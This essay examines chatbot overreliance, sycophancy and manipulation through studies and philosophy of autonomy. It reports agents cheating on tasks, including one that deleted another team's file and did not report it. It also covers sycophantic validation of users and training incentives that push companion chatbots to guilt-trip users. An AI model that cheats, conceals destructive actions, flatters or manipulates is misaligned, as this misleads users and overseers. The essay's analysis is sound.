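A more accurate system can leave users worse off if they check it less, but it doesn't always. Suppose a system makes 20 errors in 100 answers and its users catch half, so they accept 10 errors. If an improved version makes 5 errors and users stop checking, they accept all 5. Their overreliance rate, the share of errors they accept, has doubled, but they are still better off. They would be worse off only if the remaining errors did more damage, or if they started asking the system many more questions or riskier ones.

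### Why strong performance misleads

A company's accuracy figures usually show how often a model succeeds on a single attempt. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how consistently models succeed on questions that people find easy. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The test has 136 families of four closely related questions. The researchers ran each question six times on each of 18 models, then calculated the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each.

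The five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on one try, but averaged only 86 per cent when all 16 answers to a question had to be right. If a model with 97 per cent accuracy made errors independently, it would get all 16 right about 61 per cent of the time (0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.61). The actual results were better because errors cluster, with models failing some questions every time and never failing others.

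Users can't easily predict which questions a model will get wrong. When one of the 12 best models failed any question in a family of four similar ones, it usually failed only one and got the other three right on every attempt. Testing a chatbot on one question therefore tells a user less than they might think about how it will handle a very similar one. Users also can't judge by how hard a question seems to them. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while the models struggled with counting objects and reading text in images, which people found easy.

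The 86 per cent figure shouldn't be read as an estimate for an airline's chatbot, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong, and 73 per cent of the wrong answers involved visual perception. People also made mistakes, with 91 per cent of individual human answers correct on the 136 original questions from which the researchers built the families. The best models can therefore be more accurate than a person overall and still fail where a person would never think to check.

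An agent, meaning a system that carries out a task in several steps, can also appear to succeed when it hasn't. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rates ranged from 0.8 per cent of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

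The estimates are rough. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1 per cent of runs, with a plausible range of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, but uncertainty of that size can't explain the gap between the best and worst models. Gemini 3.8 Flash also answered 87 per cent of the questions in Humanity's First Exam correctly on a single try, so decent accuracy evidently doesn't rule out frequent cheating. A user who checks only whether the job looks finished will count many cheating runs as successes and trust the agent more after each one.

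### Warnings and expressed uncertainty

Many chatbots display a notice that they can make mistakes. Whether the notice helps users is a separate question from whether it shifts responsibility to them. Unlike disclosing a particular manipulative tactic, a general warning gives users no clue about what to look for, so those who take it seriously may discount everything the chatbot says.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) uses a measure that can detect this. Participants answer a question, see a model's advice and answer again. The measure divides the rate at which they switch to good advice by the rate at which they switch to bad advice. If a warning cuts both rates by a third, the ratio stays the same, which shows that people have become more cautious but no better at telling good advice from bad. For the physicians, the ratio was about 4 without a supporting source (34/8) and about 1.2 with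 one (77/65).

The consent form in Jones and colleagues' experiments told participants that the study involved some deception, which was a general warning of sorts. But when participants got no feedback on their answers, an assistant that had consistently argued for wrong answers still persuaded them 48 per cent of the time. An assistant with a perfect record persuaded them 38 per cent of the time, and the researchers regard the two as equally persuasive. The notice was plainly not enough to protect participants, though the study doesn't show how much it helped because it didn't compare people with and without it.

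Feedback worked much better. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted the helpful assistant 67 per cent of the time and the unhelpful one 21 per cent. Reliance started high and fell only as people saw evidence of errors. Outside a laboratory, people often see that evidence too late, as the airline's customer did after paying, and a user with a delusion may never see it.

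Expressed uncertainty is more specific than a general warning because it can vary from answer to answer. Steyvers and colleagues found that people were least confident in answers containing "I am not sure", more confident in those containing "I am somewhat sure", and most confident in those containing "I am sure". The researchers then simulated a model whose wording matched its internal confidence by keeping only the responses in which the two agreed. People's confidence became better calibrated, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

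Their answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, however. Most participants lacked the expertise to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model had been right on 39 per cent of those questions. A customer who reads "I am not sure about this fare rule" can call the airline, so admitting uncertainty would probably be more useful in ordinary life than in this experiment.

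Expressions of doubt also have to appear when the model is likely to be wrong. In Humanity's First Exam, an AI judge found that Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39 per cent of the failures it examined, Google's in 14 per cent and OpenAI's in 7 per cent. Kelly and colleagues did not label correct answers in the same way, so even the 39 per cent might reflect a habit of hedging rather than an ability to detect errors.

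How users work with an answer may matter more than any text they read beside it. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) followed 77 people using a chatbot that researchers had set up to give plausible misinformation. Participants who accepted little of it tended to read the task carefully first and to work more independently after verifying the chatbot's response, while those who accepted a lot kept going back to its answers. Careful users may differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that teaching these habits would protect everyone.

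### Distrusting a system that is right

Underreliance can be as harmful as overreliance, according to *The Decision to Verify* (2026), though researchers have studied it less. A patient who dismisses a correct warning about a symptom may suffer as much as one who believes a false reassurance.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, participants overrode the AI advice in 30.5 per cent of trials, and about two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. Since three-quarters of the advice was correct, rejecting it at random would have done only slightly worse. The physicians also rejected good advice when they saw no supporting source. They resisted nearly all the bad advice but passed up 66 per cent of the advice that would have corrected their own mistakes.

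The invented user accepted 76 right answers and 14 wrong ones. If a warning makes her indiscriminately cautious and she rejects half of each, she avoids 7 errors but loses 38 right answers. She is better off only if an error harms her more than about five times as much as a right answer helps her. That is surely true for a lawyer filing citations, but probably not for someone choosing a film. If she can check the answers easily, she doesn't have to make this trade-off.

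## Judging the damage to the user's autonomy

Whether a decision was good doesn't determine whether it was autonomous, since a person can make a bad decision that is entirely her own or be steered into a good one by somebody else. A user who trusted a false answer therefore may or may not have lost some of her autonomy. Philosophers broadly agree that brainwashing destroys autonomy but disagree about why, and their disagreement affects what to look for in the chatbot cases.

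### Endorsement, competence and independence

Harry Frankfurt started from the fact that people have desires about their own desires. A smoker can want a cigarette and also want not to act on that desire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), accounts of this kind treat a person as governing herself when she endorses, on reflection, whatever moves her to act. An addict who would rather resist the drug isn't autonomous in taking it, but one who doesn't object to his addiction is. The endorsement need not be rational or well informed, and its origin doesn't matter.

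Suppose the companion chatbot's user wanted to go to bed but stayed because she felt guilty. If she would disown the guilt once she thought about it, she wasn't governing herself when she stayed. This account fits the user with the delusion much less well. He may wholeheartedly endorse everything he does about it, and the account then implies that he lost no autonomy. Gerald Dworkin's version helps by adding the condition that the person's reflection must not itself result from manipulation, deception or similar influences. But we then need to know which influences this condition rules out, and we can't determine that from endorsement alone.

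Other philosophers look at whether the person had the information and competence to choose. The encyclopedia distinguishes a stricter and a looser version of this idea. In the stricter one, a person must be able to recognise and act on the reasons that actually exist. In the looser one, she only has to be able to check her motives against her other beliefs and desires, and change them if they don't hold up, which she can do even if many of her beliefs are false. The airline's customer easily passes the looser test, since he asked a sensible question and acted sensibly on the answer. He may fail the stricter test, because the false answer hid the most important reason from him. The lawyer had both the training and the means to find out the truth. In the delusion case, the ability to question one's own beliefs was probably already weak, and a chatbot that agrees leaves the person with fewer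 occasions to use it.

A third approach concerns other people's control. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), held that an autonomous person needs adequate mental abilities, a decent range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. Coercion takes options away, whereas manipulation distorts how a person decides. Relational accounts, which owe much to feminist philosophy, look more closely at how people affect one another. Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar, quoted in Baumann (2008), say these accounts share a conviction that people's identities form within social relationships. On some of these accounts, others can damage a person's autonomy by keeping her from developing the self-respect or self-trust she needs to form her own views. An AI companion that made its user feel cruel whenever she left might do this over time, even if every evening with it was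 pleasant.

### How a false belief can spoil a choice

An example about consent from the philosopher Tom Dougherty illustrates the mechanism. Candace asks Courtney to store some antique skis that once belonged to Stalin. Courtney won't store anything that belonged to a dictator. Candace knows both facts but doesn't mention the skis' history, and Courtney agrees to store them.

Most people would say that something is wrong with that agreement. Courtney agreed to store what she thought were old skis with no objectionable past. She would have refused if she had known about their past (philosophers call such a fact a deal-breaker), so she hasn't authorised what she is now doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the general form of the argument. If I let myself be moved to do something because I wrongly think it is a way of avoiding a certain result, there is an obvious sense in which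 I haven't authorised what I am actually doing.

The same steps work for a purchase. In the airline case, as Li and colleagues recount it, the chatbot told a passenger that he could apply for reimbursement after flying. He therefore chose a ticket with a later refund and got one without it. If he would otherwise have found a cheaper flight or stayed at home, the refund was a deal-breaker and the false answer undermined his choice. If he would have paid the full fare regardless, the false answer disappointed him but didn't change what he did. The lawyer plainly meant to file a brief that rested on real decisions, but filed one that didn't.

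This test is harder to apply to the delusion, because we would have to know what the user would have done if the chatbot had disagreed, and he might have ignored it. A false belief he held before the conversation can still undermine his choices, but the chatbot's share of the damage depends on whether disagreement would have made a difference.

### The objection from honest error

People often act on false beliefs. A couple might book an outdoor wedding because of a mistaken forecast and get rained on, but few people would think the forecaster had taken the decision away from them.

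To sharpen the objection, suppose two customers ask two airlines' chatbots the same question, get the same answer word for word, reason in the same way and buy their tickets, but only one of the answers is true. If a false belief is enough to reduce autonomy, the customer who got the true answer governed herself and the other didn't, although they thought and did the same things. That seems wrong, because self-government is supposed to be a relation between a person and her own decisions, and a rule in an airline's files isn't part of that relation. Endorsement accounts and the looser version of the competence account support the objection.

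A second version of Dougherty's example, in which Candace doesn't know who owned the skis either, seems to support the opposite conclusion. Courtney's state of mind is the same in both versions, so if ignorance alone made her agreement defective in the original, it should be defective here too. Another possible explanation is that the original agreement was defective because Candace controlled what Courtney knew in order to get her to agree, so Courtney was carrying out Candace's plan. That explanation doesn't apply to the second version, where Candace is as ignorant as Courtney and nobody is directing Courtney.

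On this reply, it matters who shaped the belief and for what purpose. The reply seems right about control, but Courtney still ends up with Stalin's skis in her attic, and that is a loss of some kind. Suzy Killmister's theory can account for both points because it divides autonomy into several dimensions. One of these is a person's success in turning her deliberation into action. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a person can fall short in this dimension when a false belief keeps her from doing what she intends. This can happen without anyone controlling her. It therefore helps to separate the complaint that the user's plan failed from the complaint that somebody else was directing it.

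The customer and the lawyer can complain only about a failed plan. Nobody wanted the airline's customer to believe in a refund that didn't exist, and it is hard to see what the airline stood to gain. He can justly blame the airline for carelessness, but it would be an exaggeration to say that it governed his choice.

Sycophancy falls in between. No employee of the developer decided what the user with the delusion should believe. But if training favoured agreeable answers because people approve of them, and their approval is good for business, then something other than his interest in the truth helped to shape what he heard. A developer that knew this and left the model alone because flattered users come back would be fairly close to Candace. OpenAI looks less like her, because it withdrew its flattering update to GPT-4o. If a company designed the companion's plea to lengthen conversations,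 the user can object to being controlled even if everything the companion told her was true.

### One spoiled choice and a lost habit

The mistake did not make the airline's customer any worse at making decisions. Someone who stops forming her own opinions because a chatbot always supplies one has a different problem, which can arise even if none of the chatbot's answers are false.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. This can happen in a given situation even while her abilities stay intact. Conversely, losing a skill isn't always disempowering. People who navigate by GPS have mostly lost the ability to navigate by the stars, but they are no less in charge of where they go. Losing a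 skill matters if the person needed it to see what is true, to sense what she cares about, or to act accordingly. By this standard, a lawyer loses little by forgetting citations, but if he can no longer tell whether a precedent supports his argument, he can't judge what the chatbot gives him.

Deferring to someone isn't a loss in itself, since patients reasonably defer to doctors. But Sharma and colleagues point out that the effects of choices based on distorted beliefs can accumulate. Each choice changes the circumstances in which a person makes her next decisions, and she may never notice a moment when things went wrong.

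### Experiments on flattering advice

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-known experiments on sycophancy and personal judgment. The researchers first compared eleven models with people, and found that the models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do 49 per cent more often. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time. These rates count only replies that took an explicit stand. A typical model took one on 885 of the 3,027 general requests for advice.

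Flattery of this sort can be hard to spot. Stanford Report (2026), Stanford University's news service, describes a user who asked a model whether they had been wrong to pretend to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. The model replied that this was unconventional but seemed to come from a sincere wish to understand the relationship apart from money, without explicitly saying that the user was right.

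Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a dilemma from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum that they were at fault. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Participants afterwards rated, on seven-point scales, how right they had been and how willing they were to repair things, for instance by apologising. The table compares those who got flattering replies with those who got critical ones.

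| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, with friendly or machine-like wording (804 people) | up 62% | down 28% |
| Imagined dilemma, presented as a human's or an AI's reply (801 people) | up 43% | down 21% |
| Own conflict, live conversation (800 people) | up 25% | down 10% |

The live conversations produced the smallest effects, about one point on the scale for being right and half a point for repair, but each effect came from a single chat about something that had really happened to the person. When participants wrote a message to the other party in the dispute, 75 per cent of those who got critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who got flattering ones. The flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, which may partly explain the difference.

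Participants rated the flattering replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality. In the live conversations, they trusted the flattering model's competence 8 per cent more and its integrity 9 per cent more, and were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again. Some described it as objective or fair. This matters for autonomy because people usually seek advice to get an outside view, and these participants couldn't easily tell that they hadn't received one.

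The design makes it hard to tell how much of the difference flattery caused. According to an earlier version of the paper with the same title, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), one live chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and unjustified. Nobody talked to a neutral chatbot or to no chatbot at all. The flattering chatbot may have made people surer of themselves, the disapproving one may have made them less sure, or both. The researchers had tried neutral replies, but found that people often read them as agreement. The flattering chatbot did at least endorse users about as often as the leading commercial models do, so that half of the comparison is realistic.

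There is also no independent verdict on who was right in the real conflicts. The researchers deliberately chose ambiguous ones, and some of the people who left the conversation feeling that they were right may have been. Finally, the experiments measured intentions immediately afterwards, so they don't show that anyone's relationship suffered.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) did include a group without a chatbot, and its results are more reassuring. Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,500 people ten tasks each from a set of thirty, such as investing money, dividing it with a stranger or forecasting the stock market. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Then they either chatted with an ordinary model, chatted with one instructed to be more sycophantic, or decided without a chat. The ordinary model was itself sycophantic, giving 63 per cent more arguments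 for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, after chatting with it, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's choices vary) closer together than those who hadn't chatted. Of 249 experts whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82 per cent had expected them to end up further apart.

In tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot also made people slightly more accurate, by 0.12 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann think this is because a slanted adviser still passes on information, and users who expect the slant can allow for it. The more sycophantic model weakened the effect but still didn't drive people further apart than no chat did. People found that model less useful and less enjoyable. This is compatible with Cheng and colleagues' finding, since people may prefer agreement to condemnation without wanting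 as much agreement as possible.

These results make it implausible that ordinary sycophancy generally makes people more set on whatever they were already going to do. They are weaker evidence about quarrels, where the chatbot has heard one side and has only the user's facts. In an investment task, it knows the rules and can supply facts that the user has missed. Someone who moves away from their initial leaning isn't necessarily governing themselves, either. Participants did become more confident that they had made the best decision for themselves, which counts in the chatbot's favour on an endorsement account, but flattery can also produce that confidence.

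### Disempowerment in real conversations

Sharma and McCain, both of Anthropic, and two outside co-authors looked for such damage in 1.5 million consumer conversations with the company's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, models read the conversations. A small model discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from none to severe in three categories. Reality distortion potential means that the conversation could give the user false beliefs, for example by confirming their belief in a conspiracy against them. Value judgment distortion potential means that the user hands moral judgments over to Claude, such as whether a partner is a bad person. Action distortion potential means that the user hands over decisions or actions that express their values, such as what to write to someone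 they love.

The ratings can only describe potential harm, since a transcript rarely shows what a user's real values are. Severe reality distortion potential was the most common severe rating, at 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two categories each had a severe rate between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential in at least one category, compared with under 1 per cent of those on software development, which made up around 40 per cent of all use. At the measured rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential.

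The researchers also looked for signs that the damage had happened, such as regret or actions based on a false belief. These signs appeared in 0.048 per cent of conversations for reality distortion and 0.018 per cent for action distortion, but in none for value judgments. Some users sent messages the chatbot had written for them, then came back to say "it wasn't me", which is very close to what one would look for on Frankfurt's account. But most of those who had taken on false beliefs expressed no regret and went on believing them.

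Sharma and colleagues define any inaccurate belief as disempowering, so anyone persuaded by the objection from honest error will think their definition covers too much. This may not inflate the figures by much, because outright fabrication was rare in the conversations with reality distortion potential. The most common mechanism was sycophantic validation, in which the user typically asked for confirmation, got it, and built on it. The delusion case follows this pattern, and the complaint about control has some merit in such cases.

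In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, those with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of thumbs up than average in all three categories. Approval was also above average where there were signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief. It was well below average where there were signs, often including regret, that a user's value judgments or actions had actually been distorted. A user's approval is therefore poor evidence that a conversation didn't leave her with false beliefs. It is better evidence about messages she came to regret, provided that she returned to rate them.

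Training models directly on such ratings might well make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues ran a less direct test, using a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used 360 invented prompts designed to lead a chatbot to take over the user's judgment. Selecting answers that the reward model scored highly did not much change how often the answers were disempowering.

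The figures are rough. Opus 4.5's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. The sample covers one company's chatbot, and newer models may behave differently. In conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't tell whether this reflected a change in the models, in the users, or in which users left ratings.

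Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation by itself, and Cheng and colleagues measured people only once, so neither study can show that using a chatbot gradually weakens people's habit of judging for themselves. Sharma and colleagues found people who asked for instructions before almost everything, including whether to shower or eat first. But without knowing how those people managed before they had a chatbot, we can't tell whether it made them dependent or whether they turned to it because they were already struggling.

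### How the same systems can support autonomy

A chatbot can tell people about options they couldn't have chosen because they didn't know about them. Islam gives the example of a manager who asks for different ways of looking at a problem and learns of options he might not have considered. Having an adequate range of options is part of being autonomous on Raz's account, and understanding them is part of it on competence accounts. Comparing a chatbot with a careful human adviser can mislead here, because many people would realistically have no adviser otherwise.

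Bertina and Shakeri (2026) criticize chatbots as advisers in *Irresponsible Counselors* but explain their appeal fairly. The advice is cheap, always available and covers almost any subject. People who would be embarrassed to raise something with another person may find it easier to ask a machine. For someone who is afraid of the people around her, a chatbot may be the only way to get advice without their knowing, in which case it also supports her independence.

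There is some evidence that the advice is good. Bertina and Shakeri describe an experiment in which people compared ChatGPT's answers to 50 dilemmas from newspaper advice columns with the columnists' own. Participants rated ChatGPT's answers as more balanced, complete, empathetic and helpful, though they still preferred to take their own problems to a human. But Cheng and colleagues' participants also gave higher ratings to flattery, so ratings like these can't establish that advice helps people to think for themselves. Conlon and Schwardmann's accuracy result is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on what users liked.

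More information can also narrow a person's view if it all comes from one source. Li and colleagues warn of a "consensus illusion", in which a model presents a limited perspective as if everyone shared it. A friend's advice is limited too, and friends probably flatter more than the Reddit strangers Cheng and colleagues used for comparison. But people usually have several friends, who disagree with one another, and they know something about each one's biases.

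The damage to the user's autonomy depends a lot on how the chatbot gives its advice. In Sharma and colleagues' scheme, a conversation gets the best rating for value judgments when the chatbot helps the user clarify her own values and offers several perspectives without imposing a verdict. A similar approach might work for the user with the delusion. Before saying whether it agreed, the chatbot could ask him what else might explain what he had noticed.

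## Deciding whether the influence was manipulation

The companion chatbot's plea need not contain a false statement, and the user who stays to comfort it can leave whenever she likes. If the plea is wrong, many people would say it is wrong because it is manipulative. Philosophers agree on many examples of manipulation but not on how to define it, so whether a chatbot's influence counts as manipulation often depends on which definition one accepts.

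### Persuasion, coercion and deception

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) introduces manipulation with the example of Irving, who has failed to convince Tonya to do something by giving her reasons. He might make her feel guilty, nag her, threaten to sulk, or undermine her confidence in her own judgment so that she relies on his. People commonly call all of these tactics manipulation.

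Rational persuasion gives a person reasons and lets her weigh them. According to Raz, coercion takes away options, while manipulation distorts how a person decides. Someone who hands over her wallet at gunpoint is coerced, but she may be thinking clearly. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) treats deception as a special case of manipulation. But one person can manipulate another by making her feel guilty, without telling her anything false.

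Klenk (2024) argues in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* that an influence can fall between persuasion and coercion without being manipulation. Dressing up for a job interview, for example, is neither an argument nor a threat, but it doesn't look like manipulation. He also points out that we can't identify manipulation from the words alone, because "you promised to give it to me!" can be a guilt trip or a fair reminder. A transcript of the companion's plea is therefore not enough to judge whether it was manipulation.

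Even if the influence was clearly manipulation, it may not have been wrong. Suppose Tonya has hidden a bomb, and Irving, an interrogator, manipulates her into revealing where it is. Most people would say he did the right thing. The usual view is that manipulation needs a justification but sometimes has one.

### Whether manipulation has to be hidden

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as the use of information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in their decision-making. They count an influence as hidden if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware. This fits the way people feel played when they find out they were manipulated. Tonya can treat Irving's efforts as one more fact to consider only if she knows what he is doing.

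The guilt trip is probably the best counterexample to the claim that manipulation must be hidden. Its target often knows exactly what the other person wants and how they are trying to get it, as parents do when their teenager nags them for a new phone. Klenk adds the example of an estate agent who fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies. Buyers may recognize the tactic and still be swayed by it.

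Defenders of the hidden-influence account reply that someone who knows about the pressure and can't resist it has been coerced, while someone who could have resisted but didn't has merely acted for a bad reason. Some messages that Uber sent to drivers who tried to log off said that demand was high and urged them to keep earning. The defenders concluded that these messages weren't manipulation, because the drivers could see what the company was doing.

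Those messages closely resemble the companion's plea, and the answer seems too quick in both cases. A user may recognise the guilt trip, think it silly to feel guilty towards software, and stay for another half hour anyway. She hasn't been coerced, since she can close the app. She has acted for a bad reason, but that description omits why she was given that reason.

Manipulation could instead require a hidden purpose. The user sees a lonely companion and may not think about a company that earns more from longer conversations. This definition would cover the plea but still leave out the teenager, whose purpose is obvious. Klenk also objects on moral grounds to defining manipulation as hidden influence. If exposing an influence stops it from being manipulation, the natural remedy is to teach users to spot it, which shifts the burden from the manipulator to the victim.

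### Faulty beliefs, desires and emotions

Robert Noggle's 1996 account covers guilt trips whether or not they are hidden. Noggle starts with standards for our states of mind. A belief should be true, attention should go to whatever matters most for the decision, and an emotion should suit the situation. He defines manipulation as the attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of these standards. Iago, for example, gives Othello false beliefs and unwarranted jealousy.

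On Noggle's account, the relevant ideals are the manipulator's own. Someone who sincerely thinks you behaved badly, and says so to make you feel guilty, isn't manipulating you, even if he is mistaken. But if a company designs the companion's plea to make a user feel guilty for leaving, knowing there is nobody for her to hurt, it is manipulating her, because it is trying to produce an emotion it regards as unwarranted.

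Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* offers two cases that don't fit. In one, Taylor hates drinking but drinks with his housemates to keep a cheap room in a fraternity house. In the other, a politician who cares nothing for the environment wins an election by giving voters good arguments for protecting it. Klenk considers both cases manipulation, even though Taylor may see his situation accurately and the voters end up with well-founded beliefs. His verdict on the politician is debatable, since her only fault may be insincerity, but peer pressure like that on Taylor is a standard example of manipulation.

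In a revised account published in 2025, Noggle also counts acting against one's better judgment as a mistake that a manipulator can induce. This fits the companion's user well if she thinks she should go to bed but stays up anyway. It fits Taylor less well, because Taylor may rightly judge that a cheap room is worth some unwanted drinks.

A bigger difficulty for judging chatbots is that Noggle's account requires an attempt. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) explains that this account defines manipulative acts by what the agent intends. If the plea emerged from training and nobody at the company chose it, perhaps nobody attempted to manipulate the user, even though the user feels as guilty and loses as much sleep as if someone had.

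### Indifference to reasons

Klenk proposes to identify manipulation by what the manipulator fails to care about. On his account, people manipulate when they try to influence someone to some effect but don't choose their means in order to reveal reasons to that person. A manipulator uses whatever gets you to act, which may occasionally be a good argument, while a persuader wants you to act because you see why you should. Klenk compares the manipulator's indifference to bullshit in Frankfurt's sense.

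*Interpersonal Manipulation* states the idea as two conditions, and an influencer who violates either one is a manipulator:

1. If the method had not revealed reasons to the person, the influencer would have chosen a different method.
2. The method, if used, would in fact reveal reasons to the person.

The politician violates the first condition because she would have made the same speeches even if they had revealed nothing, as long as they won votes. The second condition looks too strict, because a sincere teacher whose diagram only confuses her pupils violates it without manipulating them. Klenk's 2024 version avoids this problem because it depends only on why someone chose the means.

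The interview suit is still a problem for Klenk's account. A typical applicant wears it because it works and would wear something else if that worked better, so the account seems to make him a manipulator. Klenk might reply that the suit reveals a reason to hire the applicant, by showing that he takes the job seriously. But an applicant who dresses up without thinking about what the suit reveals doesn't seem manipulative either. Klenk could also accept that the applicant is a manipulator, since he already accepts that much manipulation is harmless, including some between lovers or between parents and small children. Calling something "manipulation" would then be a much weaker criticism.

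The account has an advantage for chatbots because it can be applied without appealing to intentions, by asking what function a means of influence has. Klenk's example is a site that offers to play the next video. If the function of that offer is to keep people watching and does not include revealing reasons to them, the offer is manipulative whatever its designers intended.

### Systems that nobody meant to manipulate

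Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) describes a hypothetical engineer at Instagram who builds an algorithm to suggest videos and advertisements that will interest people, as measured by viewing time and clicks. The algorithm ends up showing users propaganda for an insurrection alongside advertisements for guns, because people can't look away, even those who find the videos repulsive. The engineer did not foresee this. No person was trying to manipulate the users, though it may seem that something did.

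Influencing people in ways that bypass their rational decision-making isn't always manipulation, so a simple account that defines manipulation this way, without reference to intention, is too broad. For example, Daniel, who is three months sober, sees a stranger in a restaurant who looks like the former partner he used to drink with, and he suddenly wants to get drunk. The stranger's appearance has bypassed his reasoning, but the stranger hasn't manipulated him.

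The proposed solution also requires the behaviour to exist partly because it tends to have this kind of influence. The algorithm shows propaganda partly because propaganda keeps people watching more than they would rationally choose to, whereas the stranger's looks aren't explained by their effect on Daniel. A behaviour can be explained by its effects even if nobody planned it, just as flowers have a scent partly because it attracts insects.

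The amended account may still be too broad. Babies cry as they do partly because crying gets adults to respond without deliberating, but a newborn isn't manipulating anyone. "Bypassing" also needs a narrower meaning than "without deliberation". Klenk points out that we often accept what a credible person tells us without thinking it over, and this isn't usually manipulation. The same goes for a user who has good grounds to trust a chatbot and no longer questions each answer. Despite these problems, the account gives an investigator something definite to check, namely whether a plea or a compliment is there because of its effect on people.

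### How training can supply the incentive

Carroll and colleagues explain how AI systems can manipulate people without anyone planning it. They describe manipulation in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive for some behaviour if that behaviour increases its reward in training. To find such incentives, they draw a diagram of the system's choices, the relevant facts about the world, and the reward, with arrows from causes to effects. If a path runs from the choices to the reward through some fact, the system has an incentive to control that fact.

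Suppose a company trains a companion chatbot by rewarding it for longer conversations. If the chatbot makes a user feel guilty about leaving, she may stay longer, which increases the reward. The training therefore creates an incentive to make her feel guilty, although the company only asked for longer conversations.

Training can then turn the incentive into behaviour. The model was trained on many novels, which contain guilt trips, so perhaps one in a hundred of its farewells is slightly reproachful. Suppose reproachful farewells keep 30 per cent of users talking and friendly ones keep 10 per cent. Each round of training makes reproach a little more likely, until the chatbot normally says goodbye that way. This can happen without anyone writing the reproachful farewells or even noticing them. Ordinary website testing can have a similar result. Klenk describes software that compares versions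 of a page and automatically adopts whichever sells more, even if it does so by tricking people.

Training on approval works in the same way, except that it rewards whatever pleases the person giving the rating. Carroll and colleagues mention the possibility that language models sound authoritative because the tone fools raters into approving wrong answers. In the delusion case, the user's wish to be right could play the same part as guilt does for the companion. The danger increases when the reward covers a long period, because a system can't get someone addicted with a single recommendation but might do so over many. However, an incentive doesn't guarantee the behaviour, since training may never hit on it.

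For this reason Carroll and colleagues also consider intent. They say a system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They want to separate systematic patterns from flukes, not to attribute a mind to the system. There is no agreed way to measure intent, but one idea they discuss is to change what the behaviour achieves and see whether the system adapts. If a companion stopped pleading once pleas no longer lengthened conversations, that would suggest the pleas had served that purpose.

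Harm is also difficult to establish. A natural test is whether the person would have been better off without the system's action, but this requires knowing what they would have done instead. Some researchers avoid the question by counting all intentional influence as manipulation. That definition is too broad, because it would include a program that puts mathematics exercises in the order that best helps students learn.

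Carroll and colleagues agree with the hidden-influence account that manipulation is covert. They call influence persuasion if the person knows about it and assents, and coercion if she knows about it and doesn't assent. The companion's user is again hard to classify, because she may know how the plea is influencing her, disapprove of it, and remain free to leave. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) gives guilt trips as a reason to treat covertness as a useful sign of manipulation but not a requirement.

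### Choices a person would reject

Tarsney thinks that manipulation need not be covert or intentional. People know that advertisements are meant to manipulate them, he says, but the advertisements can still do so. A system can also push people consistently in one direction without behaving as if it had any coherent aim. He therefore applies the same test to choices as to beliefs. A statement is manipulative if it tends to move someone's choice further from what she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions, with all the public information and enough time to think.

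Suppose a woman would have gone to bed at eleven, and the companion's plea tends to keep her up until midnight. The plea is manipulative if, under semi-ideal conditions, she would rank staying up below going to bed, but not if she would consider the extra hour well spent. She has to rank the options for her actual circumstances, because being fully informed can change what she has reason to do. Someone who has read everything about her symptoms may have no reason to see a doctor, but she can still recognise that she should have seen one when she knew nothing.

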